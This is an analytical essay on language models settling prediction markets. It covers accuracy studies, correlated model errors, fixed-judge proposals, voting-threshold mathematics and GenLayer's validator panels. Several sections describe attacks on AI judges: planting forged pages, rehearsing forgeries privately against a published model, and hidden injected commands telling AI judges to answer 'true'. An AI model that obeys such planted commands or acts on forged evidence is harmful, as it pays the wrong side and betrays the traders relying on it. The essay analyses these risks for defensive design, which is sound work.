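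The incentive to change the article grew after Fabian published it. About $200,000 was at stake at the end of 10 March, according to The Washington Post, and traders added another $7 million while token holders debated the result. Fabian puts the total at more than $14 million, though he may have been counting trading volume. When a market stays open during a dispute, bettors can identify the crucial evidence and then bet more on getting it changed. Offering the other journalist a share of the winnings was also cheap, since the briber would pay nothing if the attempt failed.

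### An AI adjudicator in the same position

An AI adjudicator bound to the named source would have paid the same people in the Myrnohrad and Paris bets. It would have answered Yes if it had checked the map while the patch was there, because the intersection was red. It would have reported a high of 22°C from the station's readings for 15 April. Both answers follow the rules, and a more capable model would give them more reliably, so an attacker who controls the source benefits from the model's accuracy.

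Better wording helps only if the adjudicator can apply it. Under the rules of a similar market, in Struct's *Will Russia enter Myrne by...?*, "temporary glitches or errors in the map will not be considered". A model with that instruction could have justified rejecting the Myrnohrad patch, but it could not have recognised the error from the map alone. The same rules allow the rival DeepState map only when the institute's is unavailable, so an adjudicator that followed them strictly would have had to wait until the institute admitted the mistake on 17 November.

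An adjudicator free to compare sources would have had a good chance of getting Myrnohrad right, since it could have looked for other evidence of an advance and found none. Comparing sources would have caused trouble in Kupiansk, where the rival maps also disagreed with the institute's but the entry may have been an honest judgement. An adjudicator that rejects the named source whenever others differ will sometimes overrule a better-informed source. It also lets attackers discredit a true entry by planting a contradiction elsewhere.

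In Paris, data from neighbouring stations provided evidence against the reading, and a model could have compared them within minutes. That check doesn't require a language model. Claims Journal reports that The Weather Company now compares observations with nearby stations and weather models before Kalshi settles its contracts on them. An agent that relied on a news search might have done worse. Insurance Journal's report appeared eight days after the second spike, and Kota's system discards anything published more than a day after the resolution date. The warnings on the evening itself came from members of Infoclimat, a French weather association, and a model might well have trusted an official reading over their forum posts.

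The missile market would have been the hardest of the three for an adjudicator that compares sources. It would have found Fabian's report, a video of the explosion and a military summary that mentioned no strike. A model could take that omission as proof that there had been no strike, the mistake Kota's models made about Glen Powell. It might also have found the doctored email, a clear case of planted evidence that people were already quoting on X. Counting pages would not have helped much, because some of them repeated Fabian's report. One of the men who wrote to him complained that an Indian business site was already citing it.

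If Fabian had given in, the adjudicator would have read a correction under the original reporter's own byline on an established newspaper's website.

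## How accurately language models settle prediction markets

When nobody has tampered with the sources, language models settle most prediction markets correctly. In most published tests they matched the official outcome roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time, scoring near-perfectly on sports but much lower on politics and company news. Someone who wants a false verdict will therefore sometimes get one without planting a page, and on other questions may need to plant very little.

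### Sports, politics and timing

In March 2025 Chainlink reported a test of an AI system on 1,660 settled Polymarket outcomes, all from markets with more than $100,000 in trading volume. The system, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, rewrote each question with explicit dates, searched the web, collected the full text of the pages it found and reasoned from that text to an answer. It matched Polymarket's outcome 89.3 percent of the time overall, and 99.7 percent of the time on sports, 85.0 percent on cryptocurrency and 84.3 percent on politics.

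A finished game has an official score that many sites publish. But to settle whether Elon Musk tweeted about Dogecoin more than three times in March, the system has to find and count the tweets itself, because journalists rarely publish counts that few readers want. The model also confused pages written before an event with pages written after it, which is why adding dates to the question helped. Kota points out that the test did not exclude events GPT-4o might have seen in training, and that heavily traded markets get more press coverage than most. The model would probably do worse on an obscure market.

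UMA started its own experiment, the Optimistic Truth Bot, in the same month. The bot posts its recommendations on X while people still make the real proposals. UMA (2025) describes the bot's three layers in a July post. A router classifies each question as price, sports or general. For prices and sports, a "solver" writes a short program that fetches the figure directly from the exchange Binance or a sports-data service. For general questions, another solver searches the web through Perplexity, and a filter deletes every sentence that lacks a link. An overseer then checks the answer and rejects it if Polymarket's live price implies at least 85 percent confidence in the opposite outcome. After four failed attempts, the bot marks the market "Too Early", waits five minutes and tries again.

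In its June announcement, UMA (2025) advertised accuracy "upwards of 90%", but the bot's running accuracy over more than 3,000 markets was about 78 percent. It reached 95 percent only when UMA excluded "Too Early" and 50–50 resolutions. The bot scored 99.3 percent on sports and asset prices. On "mention markets", where people bet on how often a speaker will use a particular word, it scored 72 percent even with the "Too Early" cases excluded.

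UMA attributes the gap between 78 and 95 percent to the bot's caution. Some caution is useful, since people often propose answers too soon. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, found that premature proposals caused more than half of the Polymarket challenges they observed, and UMA's own figure is over 80 percent. But a bot that keeps answering "Too Early" after the result is known only delays paying the winners.

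The overseer's price check makes it hard to tell from these scores how well the bot weighs evidence. Once an event is over, traders usually know the result, so the price gives the bot the crowd's answer. The check also helps defend against planted pages. If someone planted a convincing page in support of an outcome trading at 10 cents, the overseer would still reject it, unless the attacker first pushed the price above 15 cents. But consulting the price lets bets sway the verdict, and the attraction of using a model was that they couldn't. The check would also be weaker on Delphi, where, according to Gensyn, AI judges settle markets that AI traders have priced. If the judges and traders use similar models and read the same pages, the price may reflect the same mistake as the verdict.

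### Agreement with the token vote

Wen and colleagues tested five models with web access on 259 disputed markets that had reached a final ruling. They asked the models to apply Polymarket's rules, using only information from before UMA's decision. Each model answered three times, and its majority answer counted. DeepSeek V3.1 agreed with UMA on 89.6 percent of the markets, Qwen Max on 89.2 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 88.0 percent. GPT-4o agreed on 78.4 percent, and a version of it built for search agreed on 71.4 percent.

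That search version gave the same answer in all three runs on 86 percent of the markets, so it must often have repeated the same mistake. Asking one model several times removes random errors but not a misreading that the model makes every time.

The study measures agreement with token holders, who are not always right. A model that correctly said no minerals deal had been signed would have been marked wrong. The date limit was only an instruction in the prompt, so a model could have come across news of the ruling. Scores near 90 percent on disputed markets are still impressive, but they may overstate how well the models would have done before the ruling was known.

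### Three models on 1,189 Kalshi questions

Kota's May 2026 study controlled the evidence more strictly, since the search engine itself filtered pages by publication date. The study compared GPT-5 nano, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B, alone and in combination, on Kalshi markets that had closed after April 2025, using Kalshi's own decisions as the correct answers. Its tables label the OpenAI model GPT-4o, so there is some doubt about which one ran.

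| System | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama alone | 81.24% |
| OpenAI model alone | 82.34% |
| DeepSeek alone | 82.42% |
| Majority vote | 82.93% |
| Confidence-weighted vote | 83.43% |
| Debate | 76.11% |

The confidence-weighted vote gives more influence to models that report more confidence. It beats DeepSeek by 12 questions out of 1,189. Kota calls this improvement significant, but the paper's significance tests compare the combined systems with one another, not with DeepSeek. The sample is also effectively smaller than 1,189, because the questions come from only 703 distinct markets.

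Accuracy again depended on the subject. The weighted vote scored 92.9 percent on sports, 79.4 percent on politics, 66.1 percent on cryptocurrency and 58.0 percent on companies. On elections it scored 91.3 percent, below the best single model's 95.0 percent, because the other two models sometimes outvoted that model when it was right.

### Why the vote gained so little

Suppose that each of three models is right 82 percent of the time and that their errors are independent. A majority vote is right if all three are right or if exactly two are, so its accuracy would be

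$$0.82^3 + 3 \times 0.82^2 \times 0.18 \approx 0.914,$$

or about 91 percent. Kota's majority vote fell more than eight points short of that. Independent errors would have made all three models wrong together on about 7 of the 1,189 questions. In fact they were unanimous on 978 questions and wrong on about 114 of those.

One reason is that every model read the same retrieved pages. For a question about whether the S&P 500 would rise above 6,699.99, the search returned ten forecasts from 2023 and 2024 and no actual index values. The index had passed the threshold, but all three models answered No because none of the pages confirmed it.

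The models also interpreted evidence in similar ways, so different evidence would not have removed every shared error. Another question asked whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. The sources put the cuts in the House bill at about $625 billion and said the Senate would add more than $200 billion. The correct answer was Yes, but all three models answered No. They identified that the total exceeded the threshold, but answered No because no source explicitly said that a bill had become law.

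Kota measured the overlap in the models' errors with correlations, where 0 means two models' errors are unrelated and 1 means they get exactly the same questions wrong. The correlations ranged from 0.529, for the OpenAI model and Llama, to 0.689, for DeepSeek and Llama. When DeepSeek was wrong, Llama was also wrong 77 percent of the time.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, uses a standard formula from survey statistics to convert such correlations into a number of independent votes. For $k$ models with an average correlation of $\bar{\phi}$, the effective number is

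$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}}.$$

Kota's three correlations average 0.60, so the three models are worth about 1.4 independent votes. Kohli's own panel of nine models from seven families averaged 0.39, which makes it worth about 2.2. Those models judged how one sentence relates to another, and some of their shared "errors" may be defensible readings because Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. Even so, the best single model matched or beat the whole panel.

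*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that a method that chooses among models' answers can be right only on questions that at least one model gets right. In Kota's data, this limits accuracy to about 90.4 percent, because all three models failed on the other 9.6 percent. Chen tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and all of them failed on the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. That was about two and a half times as many as would be expected from the correlations between pairs of models.

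A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 percent on multiple-choice questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. When models failed, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. Using better models may not help. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more among more accurate models and among models from the same developer.

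Choosing models for their differences helps somewhat. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), panels selected for diversity gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks than other panels of similar ability. The largest reduction was 4.3 wrong answers per 100, on the difficult test Humanity's Last Exam, where the diverse panels also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered. That would be a good trade for an adjudicator if a person could answer the questions the panel left open.

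### What the debate changed

In Kota's debate, each model first answered alone, then read the other two models' anonymized reasoning and could revise its answer. Kota blames the poor result on "persuasive error propagation", in which one model's confident but mistaken reasoning leads another to abandon a correct answer. This happened to the OpenAI model, whose errors overlapped least with the others'. It gave up 26 correct answers and corrected only 16 wrong ones. Earlier research had found that debate improved models' arithmetic, but a model can check each step of an arithmetic argument and has no comparable way to check another model's reading of an ambiguous news report.

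However, persuasion explains very little of the drop. The models changed only 88 of their 3,567 answers, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better, for a net loss of two. Most of the drop came before the debate. In the debate version, all three models agreed from the start on 1,002 questions and were wrong on about 198 of them, compared with 114 out of 978 in the version without debate. Both versions used the same models and evidence but different first-round prompts, so the prompt wording is the most likely cause.

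If so, whoever writes the prompt affects accuracy more than whoever chooses the number of models. The debate prompt also described the pages as "evidence provided from reputable sources", although nobody had checked them. That description would help an attacker who had planted one of the pages.

### Sending doubtful questions to people

Disagreement among the models was a useful warning of possible errors. Kota divided the questions by whether the models agreed and by whether their average confidence was above or below the median of 0.91. The error counts follow from the accuracy figures.

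| | Questions | Accuracy | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| All agree, high confidence | 563 | 97.87% | 12 |
| All agree, lower confidence | 415 | 75.42% | 102 |
| Split, high confidence | 46 | 56.52% | 20 |
| Split, lower confidence | 165 | 58.18% | 69 |

Kota proposes letting the models settle only the 563 questions in the top row (47 percent of the total) and sending the rest to people. Agreement alone would not be a safe rule, since half of all the errors were unanimous answers with lower confidence. Kota chose the threshold and measured its accuracy on the same questions, so accuracy might be somewhat lower on new ones.

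Wen and colleagues found that models can't tell from the rules alone, before anyone bets, which markets will be disputed. On a balanced set of disputed and undisputed markets, the best model was right 57 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for chance. Kota suggests letting models abstain when the evidence is thin. In the test they had to answer Yes or No, even when they had identified their evidence as only forecasts, as in the S&P 500 case.

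Twelve errors in 563 questions could still be worth money. Suppose the losing side of each of those markets traded at 1 cent and the models' answers determined the payouts. Someone who bought one losing contract in every market would spend $5.63 and collect $12 from the wrong answers. Traders would probably raise the prices once they noticed, and in the markets the models got wrong, the losing side may never have been priced that low. But if a platform publishes its model and prompt, a bettor can run them while trading is still open and, without deceiving anyone, buy only where the model is about to make a mistake.

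### Newer models

Developers have since released much stronger models than the ones Kota used. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) gives the best indication of what newer ones can do. The researchers' company, FutureSearch, used three Gemini 3 Pro agents to research each question on the live web, and Claude Opus 4.5 to decide when they disagreed. The system settled 1,499 questions. A human expert checked a random 100 and found four errors: two wrong verdicts and two questions the system should have annulled. From this the researchers estimate an error rate of 4.9 percent, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 9.8 percent.

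This is much better than Kota's 17 percent, but the questions were easier to settle. The system wrote them itself and kept only those that other agents rated "very certainly" resolvable. About one in nine passed this filter and the checks for quality and duplicates. On a real market, people bet on whatever interests them, even when it is hard to settle, such as whether a president's jacket counts as a suit.

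The Gemini agents also tended to accept search snippets at face value, without checking whether the rules allowed the source. Someone trying to mislead them might need only a convincing snippet. The Gemini agents alone would not have annulled any questions, and all five annulments came from Opus. This gives some support for combining models from different developers, even if their errors still overlap.

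The expert took 13 minutes on average to check each question carefully. At that pace, checking the 626 questions that Kota's rule sends to people would take about 136 hours. A large exchange could afford this for its bigger markets, but probably not for thousands of small ones.

Delphi already uses models of this newer generation. Gensyn lists GPT-5.3, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.6 among Delphi's judges, but gives no accuracy figure in its guide to settlement. There, Gensyn advises traders to check a creator's settlement rate, which counts the markets the creator settled, whether or not they were settled correctly.

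### Invented news and planted news

An AI system can also introduce false evidence by itself. CJR's *Polymarket's AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (2026) reports that the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University examined the AI-written news timelines on 152 Polymarket markets, each with at least $1 million at stake. It found 353 links to Associated Press stories that the agency confirmed were not authentic, among more than 65,000 entries. One entry falsely stated that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was running for president in 2028. Another cited the *Financial Times* as reporting that the United States and Iran had reached a deal. The newspaper had written only that they were "edging closer", but the entry linked to a page in a pro-Russian network that had misreported this as an agreement.

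Polymarket states that the timelines play no part in settling its markets. The 353 links concern a single news agency, so they don't give an overall error rate. Still, an adjudicator that made the same mistake on the Iran question would have paid the wrong side and cited a respected newspaper as its reason. A reviewer would have to open the link to notice the mistake.

No one tried to deceive the models in any of the accuracy tests. *The Market Is the Reward* (2026) argues that developers must test such systems against fabricated and conflicting sources. Kota acknowledges this omission and the risk that a planted page would reach all three models at once.

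Kota hopes that disagreement among the models might expose a planted page. If the page fooled only two of the three models, the split vote would send the question to a person. That would work against a clumsy forgery. A good one would be more likely to fool all three, because the models are often wrong together. If they were also confident, the system would settle the question without human review.

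The rule also gives bettors a new reason to plant evidence. A bettor who expects to lose an honest verdict could plant just enough contrary evidence to make the models disagree, which would send the question to people. If those people are UMA's token holders, the bettor may be one of them and could vote on the question.

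## The proposal to fix the model and prompt before betting opens

In January 2026 Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, proposed locking in a market's AI judge before anyone can bet. Under his proposal, in a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, the market's creator records on the blockchain the exact model version, the exact prompt and the sources the model may consult. Traders can read these and stay away if they dislike them. After the event, the recorded model runs the recorded prompt, and its answer decides who gets paid.

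### The case for a fixed judge

Hall objects that traders in existing markets can't tell in advance how someone will apply the rules. For example, traders put more than $6 million into contracts on Venezuela's presidential election. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition and international observers alleged fraud. "Official information" therefore pointed to Maduro, and a "consensus of credible reporting" pointed to the opposition. If the judge had been a fixed model, a trader could have described a hypothetical election like this one to it before betting and seen how it ruled.

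Nobody could change the judge's instructions at the last minute, either, the way Polymarket's staff changed their guidance in the minerals vote. A model with fixed weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can't take a bribe. Hall points out that committees have not solved the problem in ordinary finance. Credit default swaps pay out when a company or country defaults on its debt, and committees of large market participants vote on whether a default has happened. Critics accuse those committees of opacity and conflicts of interest, much as they do UMA.

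Hall accepts that the model will make mistakes. He says it "doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable", because traders who know how the model tends to rule can allow for that in the price. That is fair to the traders, who get the bet they agreed to. But Hall also wants the public to be able to learn from prices how likely an event is, and he objects that under a bad mechanism prices partly reflect guesses about the ruling. Prices would also partly reflect such guesses if traders allowed for the model's mistakes.

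He also concedes that someone could plant stories in the sources named in a prompt. He thinks this would be expensive at major outlets but "potentially feasible" at smaller ones, and compares it to the edited war map. He proposes naming many different sources so that no single one decides the outcome, and recommends trying AI judges on low-stakes contracts first. People would still choose which models to trust and decide what to do when a model gives an obviously wrong answer. If they could also set aside a verdict, there would again be a reason to bribe them.

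Hall works with a16z's research lab and advises technology companies and blockchain protocols. His publisher invests in the sector, although its disclaimer says the views expressed are not a16z's own. The publisher also led two of Gensyn's funding rounds, according to The Block's *a16z crypto-backed Gensyn launches Delphi, an AI-settled information markets platform* (2026), so Gensyn's support for a similar design does not independently confirm Hall's argument.

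### How much Delphi fixes in advance

Delphi comes closest to putting Hall's plan into practice. Ben Fielding, Gensyn's chief executive, told The Block that a market's creator picks the model before the market opens and that the model's weights cannot change afterwards. Gensyn also says it cannot rewrite a market's contract after launch. But traders can confirm that the weights are unchanged only for open models, such as Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, which they can run themselves. GPT-5.3 and Claude 4.6 run on other companies' computers, and Gensyn acknowledges that traders in markets using those models are trusting the cloud provider and the creator.

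Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets*, a reply to Hall, explains that a hosted model can also answer the same prompt differently on different runs. The chips perform thousands of calculations at once and finish them in a slightly different order each time, which creates small differences that can add up, so a losing trader could rerun the judge and get the opposite verdict.

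A dishonest creator could exploit this too. Creators on Delphi's test version ran hosted models themselves, so they could have run one several times and kept the answer they wanted. If a model gave the wrong answer on 20 percent of runs, a creator who ran it five times would have a $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67 percent, chance of getting that answer at least once. Gensyn's verifiable route removes this option. Bankless describes a similar system from EigenAI that gave matching results in all 10,000 test runs, though everyone checking a result has to use the same type of chip.

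### Gensyn's voting threshold

Gensyn has also tried to prove how much a neutral judge is worth when token holders can overrule it. In its design, a language model is the report layer, and token holders in the dispute layer can overturn its answer only with a large majority.

Let $e$ be the error rate of the report layer, the probability that its answer is wrong, and let $a$ be the share of votes needed to overturn that answer. An attacker wants the market to settle on a false answer, and Gensyn assumes that all the other voters are honest. If the model's answer is right (probability $1-e$), the attacker needs a share $a$ of the votes to overturn it. If the answer is already wrong (probability $e$), the attacker only needs slightly more than $1-a$ of the votes, which keeps the honest voters below the share $a$ they need to correct it.

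Gensyn treats an attack as easier the fewer votes it takes. Overturning a right answer takes $a$ of the votes, so its ease is $1-a$. Blocking a correction takes $1-a$, so its ease is $a$. Multiplying each by the probability that the attacker is in that position, and taking the larger result, gives the vulnerability:

$$V = \max\{(1-e)(1-a),\; ea\}.$$

A higher threshold makes right answers harder to overturn and wrong answers harder to correct. The best threshold is the one at which the two terms are equal:

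$$(1-e)(1-a) = ea, \quad\text{so}\quad a = 1-e \quad\text{and}\quad V = e(1-e).$$

If the model is wrong 5 percent of the time, the platform should require 95 percent of the votes to overturn it. The vulnerability is then $0.05 \times 0.95$, or 4.75 percent. If a simple majority could overturn the model, the vulnerability would be 47.5 percent.

This result depends on $e$ not changing with people's bets. Gensyn calls a report "credibly neutral" if it depends on the truth and the state of the world but not on who holds which bets. If bettors can shape the report, they can push $e$ anywhere between 0 and 1. The vulnerability is $1-a$ at one extreme and $a$ at the other, so the larger of the two is at least one half, and exactly one half only when $a$ is one half. Gensyn concludes that UMA can't improve on a simple majority, because anyone who proposes an answer there can see the bets first.

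Vulnerability is an index of how exposed the system is, so 4.75 percent is not the chance that an attack will succeed. The formula leaves out the price of votes and the size of the bet. At UMA's turnout of about 22 million tokens and the May 2026 price of 51 cents, 95 percent of the vote would cost roughly $10.7 million, but 5 percent only about $560,000. The nine wallets that cast about half of UMA's votes already average more than 5 percent each.

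A 95 percent threshold also requires the honest voters to be almost unanimous. If more than one in twenty misreads the rules, a wrong answer stands even without an attacker. On the question of Zelensky's suit, token holders would probably have had to accept the model's answer.

Gensyn suggests tying the share of votes needed to overturn an answer to the model's confidence, so that 80 percent of the votes could overturn an answer given with 80 percent confidence. Doubtful verdicts would then be easier to correct. This works only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy and bettors can't influence it. A convincing planted page would probably make the model more confident in the wrong answer, which would raise the share of votes needed to correct it.

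The figures also improve when a market has several possible outcomes, because someone who has bet on one wrong answer gains nothing if the model chooses a different wrong answer. With five outcomes and a 5 percent error rate spread evenly over the four wrong ones, each wrong answer has a 1.25 percent chance, and under Gensyn's formula the lowest vulnerability to such an attacker is about 1.2 percent. But Gensyn admits that language models' errors are rarely spread evenly. A planted page would concentrate them further, because its author writes it to support one answer.

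### What planted pages do to the error rate

Gensyn leaves the manipulation of data sources to later work, although its own list of oracle failures includes the Paris thermometer. Its definition of neutrality also allows this kind of manipulation. The "state of the world" in that definition includes the news and every other trace of evidence about the event. A bettor who plants a page therefore changes the state of the world. The model reads that page but has no information about who has bet, so its report is still neutral by Gensyn's definition, even though the bettor planted the page to influence it.

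Gensyn has not published figures for this case, but its formula can supply them. Suppose that planted pages raise the error rate on one market from 5 to 30 percent while the threshold stays at 95 percent. Then

$$V = \max\{0.70 \times 0.05,\; 0.30 \times 0.95\} = 0.285.$$

The vulnerability rises from 4.75 to 28.5 percent. The attacker plants the pages and waits for the verdict. If the verdict is false, the attacker can block a correction with about 5 percent of the votes. A platform that knew the true error rate would lower the threshold to 70 percent, but the vulnerability would still be 21 percent.

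The same formula gives the vulnerability for other thresholds, including the 65 percent in UMA's documentation. The last column assumes that the planted pages always fool the judge.

| Votes needed to overturn | 5% error rate | 30% error rate | 100% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.5% | 35.0% | 50.0% |
| 65% | 33.3% | 24.5% | 65.0% |
| 70% | 28.5% | 21.0% | 70.0% |
| 95% | 4.75% | 28.5% | 95.0% |

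Of the four thresholds, 95 percent is by far the best against occasional accidental errors and by far the worst against planted pages that always fool the model. A platform has to choose the threshold without knowing which it will face. Gensyn recommends auditing the model on past questions, but this would mostly measure accidental errors. If attackers targeted one market in a thousand and raised its error rate from 5 to 30 percent, the average error rate across all markets would rise only to 5.025 percent.

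Hall's remedy of using many sources has some mathematical support. *Manipulation-Resistant Prediction Market Derivatives with Language Models*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum, considers a model that estimates a probability by averaging independent sources. With $n$ equally weighted sources, altering one can shift the estimate by at most $1/n$, which is 10 percentage points if there are ten sources. That wouldn't overturn a clear case, but it could move an estimate from 45 to 55 percent, turning a No into a Yes.

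The sources also have to be independent, and news sites often repeat one another. One reply on the forum objected that the number of websites reporting something does not show that it is true. Another argued that if a platform trusts a fixed list of sources, it might as well use them directly, without the model. That would work for a temperature or a football score, but someone still has to interpret several news reports about a disputed election.

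Gensyn's *Markets That Explain Themselves* proposes paying traders to supply evidence and, for some questions, settling the market on what they submit. In its example, a lawyer earns money, without having to bet, for finding a contract clause that one AI model misreads and another reads correctly. Making the payout partly random limits how far anyone can change the result by withholding evidence. A verifier still has to decide whether the submitted evidence is sound, so a forger would try to deceive the verifier.

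### Rehearsing against a published judge

An attacker could test draft pages on a published judge, just as an honest trader could test it on an imaginary Venezuelan election. Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described this problem two years before Hall's proposal, in *Prospects and Challenges of Crypto+AI Applications* (2024). Nobody can check how a closed model works, but attackers can download an open one and, in words quoted by Blockhead (2024), "design heavily optimized attacks to trick the model" before using them on the real market. He warned that if someone found a way to attack an AI oracle behind a prediction market, a great deal of money could disappear at once.

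Suppose that each draft page has an independent 2 percent chance of fooling a particular judge. An attacker who tests 200 drafts in private then has a $1 - 0.98^{200}$, or about 98 percent, chance of finding at least one that works. At half a cent per run, roughly what UMA's bot costs per question, the 200 tests cost a dollar.

Failed drafts never appear online, so they raise no suspicion, and the attacker can wait for a successful one before betting. In the condition for a profitable attack, $pG > C + qF$, rehearsal increases the chance of success $p$ and adds almost nothing to the cost $C$. If the judge also publishes its reasoning, the attacker can see why a draft failed. The attacker can't fully rehearse the search, because other pages will appear before the verdict and the judge may not retrieve the planted one.

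Traders already seem to exploit settlement rules known in advance. Polymarket offers five-minute bets on the price of Bitcoin, which settle on a Chainlink price at the end of each period. CryptoNexa's *Stanford study pins Polymarket bitcoin settlement manipulation on contract design* (2026) reports that a study of about 16,000 of these contracts found bursts of buying or selling on the exchange Binance in the final seconds, after which prices reversed. These traders would have been moving a price rather than planting a web page, but they too benefited from knowing exactly what the oracle would read and when.

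Attackers can also search published rules for weaknesses. *Can AI Fix Bad Rules?*, a follow-up from Hall's newsletter, describes an experiment in which GPT-4.1 graded 10,000 resolution rules from Kalshi and Polymarket for ten kinds of flaw. Given a disputed contract and an undisputed one, a statistical model trained on those grades picked out the disputed one about three times in four. The strongest warning signs were a vague question, uncertainty about which person or organisation counted, and no named source.

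Wen and colleagues had much less success when they simply asked language models which markets would be disputed, though the two scores are not directly comparable. GPT-4.1 may also have memorized some of the better-known disputes, as the newsletter acknowledges. The researchers hope platforms will use the method to improve contracts before trading starts. A reader commented that lawyers could use it to find loopholes, and a bettor could use it to choose a target. On Delphi's test version, Gensyn found that a vague prompt was the easiest way to get a wrong settlement. Gensyn now gives market creators templates with places for definitions, sources and unusual cases.

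### Keeping part of the judge secret until betting closes

The platform could hide the prompt to make rehearsal harder. The creator would publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the prompt before trading and the prompt itself afterwards, so anyone could confirm it had not changed. But this would defeat one of Hall's main aims, which was to let traders inspect the judge before betting. The creator would also be the only person able to rehearse, and on Delphi the creator keeps a position in the market.

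Computer security specialists have argued for decades against relying on secrecy about how a system works, as *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”* (Peter Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) discusses. A new secret for each market would be less fragile than a permanently secret design, since a leak would compromise only one market.

Hiding the model has similar drawbacks. Buterin notes that an input designed to fool one model often fools another, so an attacker can practise on a substitute. He would also strictly limit who can query the model and how often. A betting platform can't impose such limits on GPT-5.3 or Claude 4.6, which are available to the public. It could impose them on a private model, but traders would then have to trust the platform.

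Cryptography could in principle prove that a hidden model had run correctly, but in 2024 Buterin estimated that proving some of the steps would take about 200 times as much computation as performing them. Secrecy would be a better defence against carefully tuned commands than against planted evidence, because a well-made false weather report doesn't depend on the exact wording of the prompt, and the models in Kota's test tended to make the same mistakes.

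Another option is to choose the model at random after betting closes. If a page fools only one of three possible judges, its chance of success falls from certainty to one in three. Those odds would still be profitable on average, before expenses, for someone who bought contracts at 10 cents. If the page fools two of the three, a random choice leaves a one-in-three chance of the right answer, whereas a majority vote would always be wrong. If it fools all three, random choice makes no difference. Traders would also find it harder to predict how the judge would interpret an ambiguous rule.

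Choosing the sources late could help more. Suppose a market names five news outlets and the judge follows the majority. An attacker who gets a false story into three of them wins. If the market instead names 20 outlets, and the judge picks five at random after betting closes and reads them immediately, the attacker wins with the same three stories only if the judge picks all three outlets. The chance of that is 136 in 15,504, or about 0.9 percent. One of the proofs in the proposal on the Ethereum forum relies on a similar condition, that the attacker cannot see the other sources when altering one.

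This defence needs 20 outlets that report on the event independently. A national election has them, but Fielding told The Block that Delphi is meant for niche markets that larger platforms would never create, and only one or two websites may cover such a subject. A bet tied to a single map or thermometer has no other sources. Gensyn suggests that obscure markets are less likely targets because less money is at stake, but they may also be easier to attack, since a false page has fewer true ones to compete with.

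## GenLayer: a panel of models that reads live pages

GenLayer is a blockchain project whose contracts can read live web pages. Its technical documentation, *The Adjudication Layer for the Agentic Economy*, describes how the network randomly draws a small panel of validators to make each decision. Validators are the people or firms whose computers run the network, and each one chooses which model to use.

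Suppose a publisher commissions a translation and locks $2,000 in such a contract. The contract pays the translator if a project page on the translator's website lists all twelve chapters as delivered.

### From the page to the verdict

When the translator claims the money, the network picks five validators and makes one of them the leader. The leader fetches the page, asks its model whether all twelve chapters are there, and proposes an answer. The other validators test the proposal and submit encrypted votes, which they reveal afterwards. If at least three of the five agree, the contract provisionally accepts the answer. Otherwise another leader tries, and if every leader fails, the result is "Undetermined".

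Two models rarely word an answer identically, so on GenLayer a contract's author writes a rule for when two answers count as equivalent. In one of GenLayer's examples, two averages of a product's ratings are equivalent if they differ by no more than 0.1. For the translation, the answers only need to match on yes or no.

Anyone can then appeal during a limited period by posting a bond. New validators join the panel and vote on whether to reopen the case. If they vote to reopen it, a new leader reads the page and the enlarged panel votes on the new answer. Each further appeal doubles the panel, until there is a majority or every active validator has taken part (the network allows 1,000). A successful appellant earns a reward, and an unsuccessful one can lose the bond.

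An author can also keep the right to replace a contract's code, including the prompt and the web address. The publisher should check who holds that right before paying in.

### Repeating the task or checking the answer

The author also decides how the validators test the leader's answer. They can repeat the whole task, as in GenLayer's sample contract about a wizard guarding a gold coin. An adventurer asks for the coin, the leader's model decides whether to hand it over, and each validator puts the same request to its own model and compares the two decisions. If the translation contract used this method, a dishonest translator would have to mislead at least three models. The method also costs more, because every validator has to fetch the page and run a model.

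Validators can also check the leader's answer without producing their own, which takes less computation. If the leader summarises a news article, the validators only judge whether the summary is accurate, relevant and short enough. A validator that starts from a plausible answer may miss an error it would not have made itself. The validators' models also read the leader's text, so a dishonest leader could add a command to approve it. The same attack is possible when a model compares two free-text answers. A contract's author can prevent it by allowing the leader to return only true or false.

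Some validators check only the form of an answer. In GenLayer's sample code for describing an image, they accept any description that isn't empty. That may be enough for a demonstration, but if validators for the translation contract accepted any answer that was either "true" or "false", the leader alone would decide who got the money. An appeal would not help, because the larger panel would apply the same rule and also accept either answer.

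Validators also have a reason to skip the work, since calling a model costs money and voting yes costs almost nothing. The documentation's page on penalties lists only two offences: missing the deadline for a first vote and missing the deadline for an appeal. Other pages describe penalties for supporting fraudulent transactions, but the network would need a way to identify false verdicts before it could apply them. According to its roadmap, GenLayer planned to use a test network to work out how to treat lazy and malicious validators.

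### Protections against injected commands

A hidden line on the project page telling AI judges to answer "true" would reach every validator that fetched the page. GenLayer's *Making AI on the Blockchain Safe* argues that fooling three models out of five is harder than fooling one, and that attackers can't predict which validators the network will draw. But operators may all choose the same popular model. In an October 2024 sample transaction in the documentation, the leader and the first validator listed both ran GPT-4o. Random selection also does little against inputs that work on most models, which GenLayer's *Universal Attacks* calls "particularly challenging to defend against".

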